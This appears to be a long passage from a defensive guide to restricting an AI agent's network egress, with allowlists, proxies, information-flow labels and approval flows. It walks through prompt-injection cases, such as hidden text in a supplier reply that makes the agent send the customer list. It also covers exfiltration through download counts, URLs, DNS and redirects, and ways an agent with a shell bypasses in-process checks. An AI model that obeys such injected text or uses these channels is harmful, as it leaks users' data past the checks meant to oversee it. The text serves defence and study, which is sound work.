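If Acme moved its policy unchanged from OpenShell to Waxell, the agent would gain access to the company's main website and to every deeper subdomain. Moving a policy from Waxell to OpenShell would block calls that used to work, which people would notice sooner than the extra access.

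Docker and OpenShell also accept a double asterisk. According to Docker's *Network policies*, `**.example.com` matches subdomains at any depth. OpenShell's sources conflict on whether `**` matches across dots. GitHub's *feat(policy): support host wildcards and multi-port endpoints*, which records the code change that introduced these wildcards, describes `**` as matching across dots, but a documentation change by NVIDIA (2026) describes wildcards as never crossing a dot. Anyone who needs `**` in OpenShell should test it on the installed version.

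A software upgrade can also change what a pattern matches. Netskope's *Use Glob Patterns in Private App Definitions* reports that the * in db.*.corp matched one domain level in the beta of release 140 but matches several levels from release 141. After the upgrade, the pattern also matches db.us-west-2.rds.corp, so Netskope advises customers to review their patterns before upgrading.

Docker combines the allow rules from every policy that applies to a sandbox. By default, it applies a preset called Open, which allows all destinations, to every new sandbox. Acme's list would therefore restrict nothing until an administrator turned off that default and deselected Open.

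Acme defines internal endpoints by their full host names, so none of these differences affects its list. A company that uses wildcards should check at least the bare domain, one subdomain and one deeper subdomain after every upgrade.

### Two ways to keep URLs out of the policy

Acme can avoid much of this work by giving the agent tools that don't accept a URL. The tool's code fixes the host, and the agent supplies only the part that varies:

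```
get_invoice(invoice_id):
  if invoice_id is not a whole number: return an error
  GET "https://api.acme.example:8443/v1/invoices/" + invoice_id
```

The policy can now allow get_invoice by name, but the parameter still needs a check, especially if it is text. Suppose a programmer fixed only https://api.acme.example, with no slash at the end, and let the agent supply the rest. The agent could start with .partner.example, which would change the host to api.acme.example.partner.example. Even with the slash in place, unescaped text could select a different path. Some servers also decode an encoded slash and treat it as a real one. OpenShell's proxy rejects encoded slashes in paths unless the policy permits them.

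AWS supports this design in its AgentCore gateway, which turns existing APIs into tools. The drawback of the design is that every new operation needs its own tool. For Acme, the best arrangement is probably to use narrow tools for routine calls to the billing API and customer database, and http_request with approval for each call for everything else.

If Acme keeps a tool that accepts URLs, it can instead parse the URL in a separate step before the policy rules run. In AgentCore that step is a request interceptor, a custom function that the gateway runs before it calls a tool. According to AWS's *Types of interceptors*, the function receives the call and can return a changed version. It can also return its own response, and then the gateway doesn't call the tool.

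The interceptor has to finish before Cedar, the gateway's policy language, evaluates its rules. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore gateway* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, confirms that order. In its example, an interceptor finds the user's region and adds it to the tool's arguments as "geography". A Cedar rule then reads context.input.geography and stops users in the EU from opening individual insurance claims.

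Acme could use the same method for hosts:

1. The agent calls http_request with a URL.
2. The interceptor parses the URL and applies the checks on schemes, usernames and ports.
3. It replaces the URL with separate host, port and path arguments.
4. Cedar compares context.input.host with Acme's list.
5. The tool builds the URL from the arguments that Cedar checked.

Step 5 is easy to get wrong. If the interceptor added a host argument but left the original URL in place, the tool might send the request to the URL while Cedar checked only the host argument. The two would match only as long as the interceptor ran correctly every time, and the article's own deployment script detaches the interceptors while it updates them. During that gap, an agent under an attacker's influence could pass api.acme.example as the host argument along with a URL for partner.example. If the tool builds the URL from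 the host argument, the request goes to the same host that Cedar checked, even when the agent supplies a false one.

The geography rule has a related weakness. It forbids a call if the geography field exists and is "EU", and a broader rule permits everything else. If the interceptor fails to add the field, the ban doesn't apply and the broader rule permits the call. By contrast, Acme's Cedar rule permits a call only when the host is on the list, so a missing host leads to a denial.

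The interceptor also adds its function's running time and sometimes a startup delay, while a Cedar decision takes less than a millisecond, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub. A tool with a fixed host doesn't need an interceptor to find the host.

### Requests that a check on the tool call misses

Acme's third premise is that every outgoing request goes through the check. Even a perfect host check on each tool call wouldn't make this true, because some requests start after the check or bypass it.

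Waxell's check is easy to bypass by accident. It examines a URL only when the agent's code reports one by calling `record_network_request`. The code then makes the real request separately, which Waxell's example describes as "not intercepted automatically". If a developer forgets to add the call, or the code reports one URL and fetches another, the policy never examines the real request.

A server can answer a request with a redirect, which gives the client another address to try. Many HTTP libraries follow redirects automatically, so a check that runs only before the first request misses the second address.

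A listed host can redirect the agent elsewhere even if the host hasn't been compromised. Many websites have a page that redirects visitors to an address in the query string, for example after they log in. If crm.acme.example had such a page with no limits on the address, an injected instruction could have the agent call it with an outside address that contains stolen data. The agent's request would go to a listed host, and following the redirect would send the data to the attacker. Redirects with status codes 307 and 308 also make the client repeat the original method and body, so a customer record in a POST request would go to the new address too.

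The remedy is to turn off automatic redirects in http_request. When a redirect arrives, the tool resolves the new address against the old one and runs the check again. If the new host isn't on the list, a person has to approve it. The tool should also remove Acme's credentials before following a redirect to a different host.

**Name resolution after the check.** The result of checking whether a host's address is private can be out of date moments later. Suppose an employee approves a call to partner.example, and the check finds a public address. The HTTP library then looks the name up again, but the owner of partner.example has since changed the answer to the address of a machine on Acme's network, so the request goes to that machine.

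HTTPS blocks most of these attempts because the client stops before sending the request unless the internal machine has a certificate for partner.example. The fuller remedy is to look up the name once, check the address, and connect to that same address.

**Shell commands and other programs.** If the agent can run curl, it can send requests without using http_request. So can a script the agent writes, or a package installer that the script starts.

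*enclawed* (Metere, 2026), a hardened version of the OpenClaw agent program, tries to catch misdirected requests inside the program itself. Its first layer replaces fetch, the standard JavaScript function for web requests. The replacement extracts the host from the URL with a WHATWG parser, rejects URLs with embedded credentials and compares the host with an allowlist. In the strict edition, other code can't restore the original function.

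An extension could still avoid fetch by opening a network connection directly, a gap that Metere acknowledged in earlier drafts. A second layer now closes that gap by modifying the lower-level Node.js function that opens connections, which fetch and the other standard web functions also depend on. Each extension must also declare the hosts it needs, so an invoice extension doesn't get access to every host on the company's list. The guard records any attempt to reach an undeclared host.

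Metere reports that all 95 adversarial tests passed, including attempts to bypass both layers, but Metere wrote both the tests and the guard. Metere says the guard doesn't cover network access by compiled modules that call the operating system themselves, or by separate programs such as curl and wget. For high-security use, Metere also requires controls in the operating system's kernel. A guard inside one program can catch careless extensions, but an agent with a shell can bypass it by starting another program.

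### An egress proxy, step by step

An egress proxy is a server that all outgoing requests must pass through and that can refuse them. Because it sits outside the agent program, it applies equally to http_request, curl and a script that the agent wrote a minute ago. A connection goes through these steps:

1. **Forced routing.** A firewall blocks direct connections from the agent's user account, leaving the proxy as the only way out.
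2. **Request.** For an HTTPS call, the client asks the proxy to open a connection to a named host and port, such as api.acme.example and 8443.
3. **Name check.** The proxy compares the host and port with its list and refuses anything that isn't there.
4. **Address check.** The proxy looks up the host's address, refuses forbidden ranges, and connects to the address it has just checked.
5. **Transfer.** The proxy passes the encrypted data along unread, or decrypts it and applies further rules.

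Step 1 makes the proxy compulsory. Many programs have a setting that names a proxy, but a program can ignore it. In Davidovich and colleagues' setup, a firewall rule refuses any connection that tries to bypass the proxy, including connections from programs that the agent starts. The proxy runs with administrator rights and the agent doesn't, so the agent can't shut it down or change its list. The forbidden ranges include private addresses and the cloud metadata service.

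Redirects to other hosts need no special treatment. To follow a redirect from crm.acme.example to partner.example, the client must request a connection to partner.example through the proxy, which checks that name like any other. The proxy does this check even if the programmer forgot to turn off automatic redirects.

OpenShell's rules also specify which programs may connect, so Acme could let the agent's Python process reach the billing API but block the same connection from curl.

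Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, so their requests never cross Acme's network. Acme has to disable those tools or restrict them through Anthropic's settings.

### With and without decryption

HTTPS encrypts everything between the client and the server, so a proxy that only passes data along has limited information:

| Information | Without decryption | With decryption |
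|---|---|---|
| Host and port that the client asked for | Yes | Yes |
| Amount and timing of traffic | Yes | Yes |
| Method, path and query | No | Yes |
| Headers | No | Yes |
| Body | No | Yes |

Acme's rule depends only on the host, so the left column is nearly enough. The exception is the Host header, which repeats the host name inside the encrypted request. Content delivery networks serve many companies' sites from the same machines and use this header to choose between them. A client could ask the proxy for a connection to a listed host and then put another site's name in the header. If the same delivery network serves both sites and doesn't compare the two names, the request may reach the wrong company.

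A decrypting proxy can compare a request's Host header with the host it approved. *HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (2025) describes malformed requests with several conflicting Host headers, which different servers interpret differently, just as different parsers can interpret the same URL differently. The proxy should therefore refuse any request that doesn't have exactly one Host header or whose Host header doesn't match the approved host. Acme can also stop the agent from setting this header through http_request, but the agent could still set it with a shell command.

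Decryption also lets a proxy apply rules about methods and paths, so Acme could allow only reading from a particular API. OpenShell can use it to keep credentials away from the agent, so that an injected instruction can't make the agent reveal them. The agent sends a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real credential after allowing the request.

The costs are substantial:

- **Every client has to trust the proxy's certificates.** To decrypt a connection, the proxy presents its own certificate in place of the server's. Administrators have to install the proxy's certificate authority wherever the agent's programs run, and programs that insist on a particular server certificate will fail.
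- **Some connections can't go through.** Certain services require the client to prove its identity with a certificate too, and the proxy can't do this for the client unless it holds the client's key. NVIDIA provides a setting that skips decryption for such connections, which also means skipping inspection.
- **The proxy becomes a valuable target.** It handles passwords, customer records and invoices in readable form. Anyone who breaks into it can read them all, and careless logging can leave copies behind.
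- **The proxy takes over the client's security checks.** It has to verify the real server's certificate, because the client no longer receives it. A mistake there affects every program at once.

Acme could decrypt only the connections to hosts where the method or path matters, and rely on host names for the rest. OpenShell inspects a connection's contents only if the policy turns on inspection for that endpoint, and otherwise passes the data through.

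### A Kubernetes design

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) combines several of these controls for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The design assumes that an attacker already fully controls the agent.

The agent starts with no network access. A policy then lets it reach the DNS service, the model, and a gateway that handles all tool calls. The gateway passes each tool's name and arguments to a policy engine. If the engine allows the call, the gateway forwards it to a tool server, which holds the credentials the agent lacks. Code the agent writes runs in a separate sandbox, usually with no outside access. Kubernetes checks some changes again before making them. For example, both the gateway and Kubernetes refuse to reduce a service to zero running copies, so an agent that bypassed the gateway with a stolen credential would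 still fail.

The rule that allows traffic to the model needs to use its domain name, because its IP addresses change. Standard Kubernetes network rules use addresses, so operators need an extension that looks up each permitted name and allows the addresses it finds. Google's version handles up to 50 addresses per name. Microsoft warns of possible slowdowns above about 1,000 requests per second from one pod (the unit in which Kubernetes runs software). Amazon's network plugin has no name-based rules, so its customers have to add other software or force traffic through a proxy. Because these extensions still filter by address, they can't distinguish between two sites that share one, while a proxy that checks names can.

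The published sample policy also leaves a gap by letting the agent look up any DNS name. A lookup for a name under partner.example normally reaches a DNS server chosen by that domain's owner. A compromised agent could put stolen data in the name and deliver it without opening a web connection. Acme could restrict lookups to the names on its list. If an egress proxy does the lookups, the agent may not need DNS access.

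Podala Narasimha reports no measurements and supports the design with reasoning alone, including four imagined attacks. The reasoning is strongest for attacks that have to get past two separate controls, and weaker for approved outside calls, which need some route to the internet. At Acme, the tool server that runs http_request would need that route. If the proxy let this server reach any host, the proxy would provide no second check on http_request, the tool that most needs one. Acme's gateway could instead add the approved host to the proxy's allowlist for that one call and remove it afterwards.

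### What each layer should decide

| Layer | What it can examine | What it should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tool design | Its own code and parameters | Which hosts and operations routine tasks can use |
| Check on the tool call | Caller, tool, arguments and parsed host | Allow, ask or deny |
| Egress proxy | Host, port, address and sometimes the program | Whether a connection may open |
| Acme's own API | The caller's identity and the requested record | Whether this agent may read or change that record |

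Approval should happen at the check on the tool call, where a reviewer can read the whole call and the request can wait for hours. A connection waiting at a proxy would usually time out before anyone answered, so the proxy should refuse unlisted hosts. If a script needs to reach one, the agent can make the request through http_request, where a person can review it.

With forced routing, every web request from Acme's machines has its destination checked, but only tool calls go through the check that can refer a request to a person. The proxy allows a curl request to api.acme.example because that host is on its list, and nothing checks the request's method or body unless the proxy decrypts it.

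The check and the proxy should read their hosts from the same list. If Acme removed a host from the policy but not from the proxy, http_request would start requiring approval for that host while curl could still reach it without approval.

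## Data leaks and damage through permitted endpoints

Suppose Acme's check and proxy both work, so every request reaches the host that the policy approved. The fourth premise is that a call to a permitted host discloses nothing to outsiders and does no unacceptable damage. Acme's rule depends on this being true of every host on its list.

Permitting a host doesn't settle who receives the data or what the request changes. Imagine that Acme has also listed code.example, a site that stores code for thousands of companies, and mail.acme.example, its own service for sending email. The rule then allows all four of these calls:

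| Call | Who receives the data | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| GET crm.acme.example/v1/customers/4417 | Acme's agent | Nothing |
| POST code.example/stranger/notes | A stranger | The stranger's repository gains a file |
| POST mail.acme.example/v1/send | Anyone with an email address | A message leaves the company |
| DELETE api.acme.example:8443/v1/invoices/8841 | Nobody | An invoice disappears |

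### Hosts that many customers share

A multi-tenant host serves many unrelated customers under one host name, so a rule that allows the host also allows every customer's account on it. Claude Code had this problem with Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models and data. According to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the public record of CVE-2026-54316, the flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until the fix in 2.1.163.

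Anthropic had put huggingface.co on WebFetch's list of pre-approved sites. The entry was a host name with no path, so it covered every page on the site, including repositories that an attacker controlled. It also applied regardless of any limits the user had set with --allowedTools.

Fetching a file can leak data, even though a GET request doesn't upload anything. Hugging Face, for example, counts downloads. An attacker who could get instructions into Claude Code's context could make it fetch particular files from the attacker's repositories, so that the download counts encoded a secret from the user's machine.

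MITRE's record rates the flaw's severity at 6.0 out of 10, and GitLab rates it at 6.5 using an older version of the same scale. Both scores are medium. An assessment in the record by the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation when the record appeared in June 2026. Claude Code's automatic updates had delivered the fix before GitLab published its advisory.

WebFetch's earlier flaw was a comparison that accepted lookalike domains. These requests went to huggingface.co itself, so even Acme's exact host check would have allowed all of them.

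### Internal services that forward data

The payment reminder in an earlier example went to api.mailer.example, an outside host, so Acme's rule required approval. Suppose an engineer sets up mail.acme.example, which accepts messages from Acme's software and passes them to the same email company. Once somebody adds this new host to the list, the agent can send any text to any address without approval.

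A service like this relays data from inside the company to someone outside. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly notes that if the network permits SMTP, the protocol for sending email, an injected prompt can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible email.

Other relays are harder to recognize because the people who run them would probably describe them as internal. A webhook service posts notices of new events to web addresses that customers have registered. A customer database may email the customer whenever someone adds a comment to a support ticket, and a chat channel may include guests from a supplier. Before listing one of these systems, Acme should trace where the data goes after it arrives.

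### Damage inside the company

Deleting an invoice can cause a serious loss even though it sends no data to outsiders. Acme's rule treats deletion the same as a lookup because both requests go to api.acme.example. The loss can happen without an attacker, for example if an employee asks the agent to clean up duplicate invoices and the agent misjudges which ones are duplicates.

The billing API should refuse the deletion if the agent's account lacks permission for it. That protection fails if Acme gave the agent the same account as its billing staff, because they sometimes need to delete invoices.

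### Narrowing the rule

The most direct remedy is to permit only certain methods and paths on each host. In an example from Permit.io's *Workflows & Rules*, an agent may read from and write to GitHub. A DELETE request matches no rule, so Permit.io's proxy refuses it without contacting GitHub. However, the proxy doesn't decrypt HTTPS traffic by default, so its method and path rules have no effect on HTTPS requests. An administrator who writes a read-only policy and leaves this default in place could unknowingly permit deletions.

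The HTTP method is only a rough guide to what a request does. Acme's invoice search uses POST although it changes nothing. APIs that use the query language GraphQL typically send every operation as a POST to a single path. Lens's *Policies*, the documentation for a platform that runs agents in sandboxes, describes rules based on the GraphQL operation inside the request. These rules can permit queries but refuse mutations, the operations that change data. They can also restrict an argument, for example by allowing a repository lookup with the owner "acme" but not "competitor".

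That limits access by customer as well as by host, but only at the start of the query. The Lens documentation warns that a permitted query can reach someone else's data through nested fields, and that a mutation may identify its target by an ID that the policy can't interpret. It recommends also using an access token that works only for the intended owner.

Many APIs use only a request's credential to determine which account it belongs to. If a hostile email contains a key to the attacker's own account on a file-storage service that Acme uses, the agent could upload Acme's files to that account with a request whose host, method and path all look normal. Acme can prevent this by having the proxy remove any credential the agent supplies and add Acme's own for that host, so the upload goes into Acme's account. Like rules about paths, this works for HTTPS only if the proxy decrypts the traffic.

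Binding credentials wouldn't have stopped the Hugging Face leak if the files were public, since downloading public files requires no account. Binding also doesn't help if Acme's own account can publish files or share them with outsiders.

Relays should count as external, so Acme should take mail.acme.example off the list. Every payment reminder would then need approval again, but a narrow tool could avoid most of these approvals. Its code would accept an invoice number, look up the customer's address, and fill in a fixed template, so the model would control neither the recipient nor the text.

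Finally, Acme can limit how many calls an agent makes. An agent that normally makes 200 calls a day has little reason to make 5,000. The limit should also cover records, because one call may return the whole customer list. It should apply to the agent's total for the day, so that starting a new session doesn't reset it. A volume limit reduces the damage from bulk theft but does little to protect small secrets, since a password fits in one request.

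With these changes, Acme's rule looks like this:

```
Use the first line that matches.

deny   DELETE to any listed host
ask    any call after 500 calls or 1,000 records today
allow  GET   api.acme.example:8443         /v1/invoices/*
allow  POST  api.acme.example:8443         /v1/invoices/search
allow  GET   crm.acme.example:443          /v1/customers/*
allow  POST  acme-files.cloud.example:443  /reports/*
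allow  GET   code.example:443              /acme/*
ask    otherwise

For each permitted call, the proxy replaces the agent's
credentials with Acme's own for that host.
```

The check should compare paths after parsing the URL, because a path can contain ".." segments that lead out of a permitted folder. It also needs the number of records in each response to keep the daily count.

The customer lookup still runs without approval. The post to a stranger's repository and the email both need a person's approval, and the policy blocks the deletion. If Acme's engineers later add /v1/refunds to the billing API, calls to it will need approval until someone decides otherwise. Under the original rule, the agent could have issued refunds as soon as the endpoint launched.

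This version still requires trusting parts of certain hosts and knowing what each path does. Information-flow control and OpenAI's URL check rely on other evidence.

### Fetching only URLs that are already public

A URL can carry data to whoever runs the site, because websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites isn't enough protection. A trusted site may redirect the agent elsewhere. A strict list causes frequent warnings on ordinary sites, which can train people to dismiss the warnings without thinking.

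OpenAI instead checks whether the exact URL was already public. It keeps an index of web pages, built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so a URL in the index is unlikely to contain a secret from the user's chat. The agent can fetch indexed URLs automatically. For any other URL, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

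The guarantee is meant only to stop the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URL itself. OpenAI says it doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or keep harmful instructions out of the page.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023, calls the check "a significant improvement" in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, but says that small leaks remain possible. An attacker whose site has 36 indexed pages could assign one to each letter and digit, then have the agent spell out a secret by visiting them in order. If an attacker has *N* indexed pages and can see the order of *k* visits, the visits can carry up to

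*k* × log₂ *N* bits

With 36 pages, each visit leaks about 5.2 bits, so a 20-character code takes 20 visits. Rehberger suggests caching responses or refusing repeat visits to a URL in one session. Either would make the attack harder, though an attacker with thousands of pages could avoid reusing any. Rehberger is also concerned that a developer at OpenAI might build a new feature without using the check. OpenAI's earlier protection was missing from its macOS and iOS apps.

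The Hugging Face leak worked in much the same way, using downloads of existing files as the signal. OpenAI's check would stop the leak only if those files weren't in the index.

Willison (2026) describes how researchers extracted a user's name, home city and employer through Claude's web_fetch tool, which could follow links in pages it had already fetched. Anthropic fixed this by removing that ability. A rule that allows URLs based on their source has to exclude URLs that an attacker could have supplied.

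OpenAI's method suits public web pages much better than Acme's APIs. A public crawler should never have found the URL of customer 4417's record, so the check would treat nearly every internal call as unverified. It also examines only the URL, while Acme's calls often send data in the request body, and it does not assess whether a DELETE request is appropriate. Acme could use the method for an agent that researches suppliers on the web.

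### Deciding by what a call sends

Information-flow control tracks the data in a call to determine whether the call may proceed. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes labeling the data an agent reads, carrying the labels over to anything derived from it, and then checking them before each tool call.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels data for confidentiality and integrity. A confidentiality label can list who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether the data is trusted or an outsider could have tampered with it. If a result draws on several sources, only people who may read all of them may read the result, and a single untrusted source makes the result untrusted.

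Write *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ for the sets of people who may read each source, and *R* for the recipients of a message. The message may go out if

*R* ⊆ *r*₁ ∩ … ∩ *r*ₙ

Suppose a customer called Orchard emails Acme with a question about a bill, and an employee in Acme's finance department asks the agent to reply. The agent calls mail.acme.example to send Orchard a message. Acme has labeled each invoice as readable by its finance staff and the billed customer.

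| Sources of the message | Who may read the result | May it go to Orchard? |
|---|---|---|
| Orchard's invoice | Finance staff and Orchard | Yes |
| Orchard's invoice and Acme's private credit assessment | Finance staff | No |
| Orchard's invoice and another customer's invoice | Finance staff | No |

All three calls have the same host, method and path, so even Acme's narrower rule would either allow them all or block them all. Information-flow control can allow the first call and either block the other two or send them for approval.

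The integrity labels protect against instructions hidden in Orchard's email. If the agent's main model read the email directly, everything it did next would count as untrusted, and a policy that requires trusted decisions would block the reply. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. The main model can call a second model, which has no tools, to read the email and find the invoice number. The answer goes into another variable, which the main model can pass to the billing API without reading the contents.

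If the main model needs to see an answer, FIDES can restrict that answer to a fixed set of choices. A yes or no gives an attacker very little room for instructions. The policy can also require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, such as the customer database, while letting the message text depend on the email. A line in the email asking to send the reply to a different address would then have no effect.

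CaMeL is similar to FIDES. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model writes a plan from the user's request, and another model with no tools processes untrusted data. A custom interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues write in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that CaMeL differs from FIDES mainly in that its plan can't depend on what the tools return, while FIDES can reveal a variable to the main model and accept tighter limits on later calls.

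Labels can also help prevent leaks through requests that only read data. Microsoft suggests letting read-only tools contact external services only when all their arguments are public. An agent that had just read a confidential file would then need approval to fetch anything from Hugging Face, because the file could have influenced its choice of URL.

Costa and colleagues prove that their method can stop direct flows of data, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer a little about the data from the sequence of calls. A hostile email can also make the second model write a false or empty summary. The labels don't prevent this because they only determine who may receive the summary.

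In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that a tool without labels counts as trusted and public. If Acme forgot to label its billing API, the agent could send invoices anywhere. Acme should treat unlabeled data as private and untrusted.

### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Progent's developers also used. With GPT-4o as the model and no attacks, agents completed these shares of their tasks:

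| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, but none succeeded with checks once the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Hiding untrusted text in variables restored much of the agent's lost ability to complete tasks, except on the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often used the variables badly. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. Some failures were intended, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent.

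CaMeL still reduces task completion on stronger models. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that on GPT-5.1, CaMeL completed 77.0% of tasks, compared with 98.4% for an undefended agent. *DefenseComposer* (2026) found that CaMeL completed only 30.0% of tasks in its tests and used 4.86 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. CaMeL can also slow agents down. In *AttriGuard* (2026), tasks on one model took an average of 165 seconds with CaMeL and 11 seconds without it.

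The security results vary too. In tests on small models, *CapLite* (2026) found that only 20 of 13,935 attacks got past CaMeL. But *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's approach to an agent that runs shell commands and found no measurable reduction in successful attacks, a conclusion it limits to its own adaptation. Apart from *INFUSE*, the papers making these comparisons propose competing defenses, so they may not have set CaMeL up as well as possible.

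The choice of policy can matter as much as the mechanism that enforces it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies on the same enforcement system. Agents completed 33.2% of tasks under FIDES's policy and 62.5% under a policy based on where data came from. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under both.

Much of the lost work comes from label creep, the spread of restrictive labels. If Acme's agent opens the credit assessment early in a task, every later message may count as drawing on it, even if the model used nothing from it. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this in multi-agent systems in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). Restrictive labels spread less when the work was divided among more agents and when only certain agents had the sensitive tools. No arrangement stopped the spread completely,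 so the researchers conclude that such systems also need a controlled way to relax labels.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *APPA*. Their system, also called APPA, can read untrusted material in a temporary branch of the conversation, then discard the branch and keep only a few values in a fixed format. When it blocks a call, it also lists ways to make the call acceptable. In 20 corporate scenarios, agents using APPA completed 87% to 91% of runs, and no attacks succeeded. Unguarded agents completed 90% to 92.5%, but attacks on them succeeded at least 30% of the time. Twenty scenarios are too few to show that agents using APPA would do as well on a company's own tasks, and at least one author works for Archestra, a vendor.

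Kolluri and colleagues argue that task completion alone is an unfair measure. Most of these comparisons count a blocked call as a failure, while the undefended agent can act as though a person had approved everything. At Acme, a blocked call could go to a person instead. When blocked calls were handled this way on AgentDojo, basic label checks cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 compared with asking about every consequential action, without reducing the number of completed tasks. Telling the agent about the labels and policies helped further, because it could take them into account when planning.

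Acme can add labels gradually. Its narrower rule already handles routine lookups, so labels would help most with mail.acme.example, where the host doesn't indicate who will read the message. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams, its chat service, could serve as a model. If untrusted text might have influenced the decision to post, the policy checks whether every member of the channel is allowed to read the message. If so, it allows the call. Otherwise, it prompts the user with the names of the people who would gain access.

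## Human approval of calls to outside endpoints

Under the policy, a person decides whether Acme's agent may call a host that isn't on the list. The fifth premise is that this person decides well. That depends on how carefully people read approval requests and on what they have to approve, which varies widely between products.

### Four parts of an approval

An approval has four parts: what the approver sees, what the approval covers, who gives it, and what happens if nobody answers. The table compares four approval flows. NemoClaw is NVIDIA's package for running agents inside OpenShell, and the policy advisor is an optional OpenShell feature. TAP is a proxy from human.tech that checks agents' API requests.

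| Flow | Approver sees | Approval covers | Who approves | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NemoClaw | Host, port and program, plus method and path if available | The endpoint, until someone destroys the sandbox | An operator with access to the machine | The request stays blocked |
| OpenShell policy advisor | A proposed rule and the agent's reason for it | Every call that matches the rule | A developer outside the sandbox | The request stays blocked and the agent's wait times out |
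| Claude Code's WebFetch | The fetch that Claude is about to make | One fetch, or the domain permanently | The user | The agent waits |
| TAP | Method, URL and a preview of the body | One request, or similar requests for a limited time | People the company has chosen | The request expires, by default after an hour |

According to NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests*, a NemoClaw operator presses *a* to approve a blocked request or *x* to reject it. Capital *A* approves all pending requests after one confirmation, so a tired operator can approve them without reviewing each one. The details on screen don't include the request body, so the operator can't see what data a request carries.

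When a user answers a WebFetch prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code can fetch from that domain without asking in every later session in the same code repository. Anthropic says Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. That is a good principle, but a domain rule only partly meets it, because the user sees the domain name but not the URLs that Claude will later fetch from it.

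The policy advisor asks about something narrower. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes a process that would look like this at Acme:

1. The agent requests a price list from partner.example, and OpenShell blocks the request.
2. The error message gives the agent the host, port, program, method and path.
3. The agent drafts a rule that would permit the request and submits it.
4. A developer reads a summary of the rule, such as "partner.example:443, allow GET /v1/prices", and approves or rejects it.
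5. After an approval, the agent retries the request once. After a rejection, it receives the developer's reason and can propose a narrower rule.

The developer approves the rule itself, and the agent's explanation is only supporting context. This matters because an attacker who has influenced the agent can influence its explanation too. The agent also chooses how broad a rule to propose, so the format doesn't help a developer who approves every proposal. NVIDIA leaves the feature off by default.

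TAP gives a company the most control over who approves. human.tech's *Policies & Approval* describes settings that name the approvers for each credential, require more than one approver, or require a passkey such as a fingerprint or hardware key. At Acme, the employee who gave the agent its task wants it finished and is therefore a poor judge of whether customer records should leave the company. Acme could require someone responsible for the data to approve calls that carry these records. A passkey also makes it harder for an agent with access to the approver's browser to approve its own request.

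### How a harmless first request opens the way

Suppose an employee asks Acme's agent to compare packaging suppliers. The agent wants to read one supplier's prices:

```
GET https://partner.example/v1/prices?item=envelopes
```

The request contains nothing private, and the employee rightly approves it. The supplier's reply includes hidden text telling the agent to request a quote and attach Acme's customer list "for volume pricing". The agent then sends this:

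```
POST https://partner.example/v1/quotes
body: names, addresses and balances of 214 customers
```

If the first approval opened partner.example for the session, nobody sees the second request before it leaves. The approver made a correct decision about the price list, and the software applied it to the customer list. Here is how different scopes treat three later calls:

| Later call to partner.example | Host approved for the session | Method and path approved | One exact request approved |
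|---|---|---|---|
| The same price request again | allow | allow | ask |
| GET /v1/prices with a customer's address in the query | allow | allow | ask |
| POST /v1/quotes with the customer list | allow | ask | ask |

Permanent approval of the host gives the results shown in the session column, but it still applies next month, when the person who granted it may have forgotten doing so.

Approval by method and path stops the POST, but a short secret can still leave in the query string of an ordinary GET request. TAP's temporary grants have the same limitation. An approver can allow similar requests for 15 minutes to 4 hours if they use the same credential, method and route, but human.tech doesn't include the body among the matching criteria. An agent granted POST /v1/quotes for a request for 500 envelopes could therefore send the customer list under the same grant.

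The strictest remedy is to bind the approval to one complete request, including its body:

```
when the verdict is "ask":
  save the complete request: method, URL, headers and body
  show it to the approver

if the approver accepts before it expires:
  mark the saved request as used
  send the saved request

otherwise:
  discard it and tell the agent
```

The software sends the copy of the request that the approver saw, so the agent can't change anything after the approval. It marks the copy as used before sending it, so two simultaneous attempts can't both go through. If the connection then fails, the agent has to ask for approval again, which is better than risking a duplicate order. The approval screen must make the whole request body available, because a preview may omit the part that matters.

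Few agent products work at this level of detail. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews agent products and mostly lists permissions that cover a whole tool. The most specific permissions it lists depend on the values of a tool's parameters.

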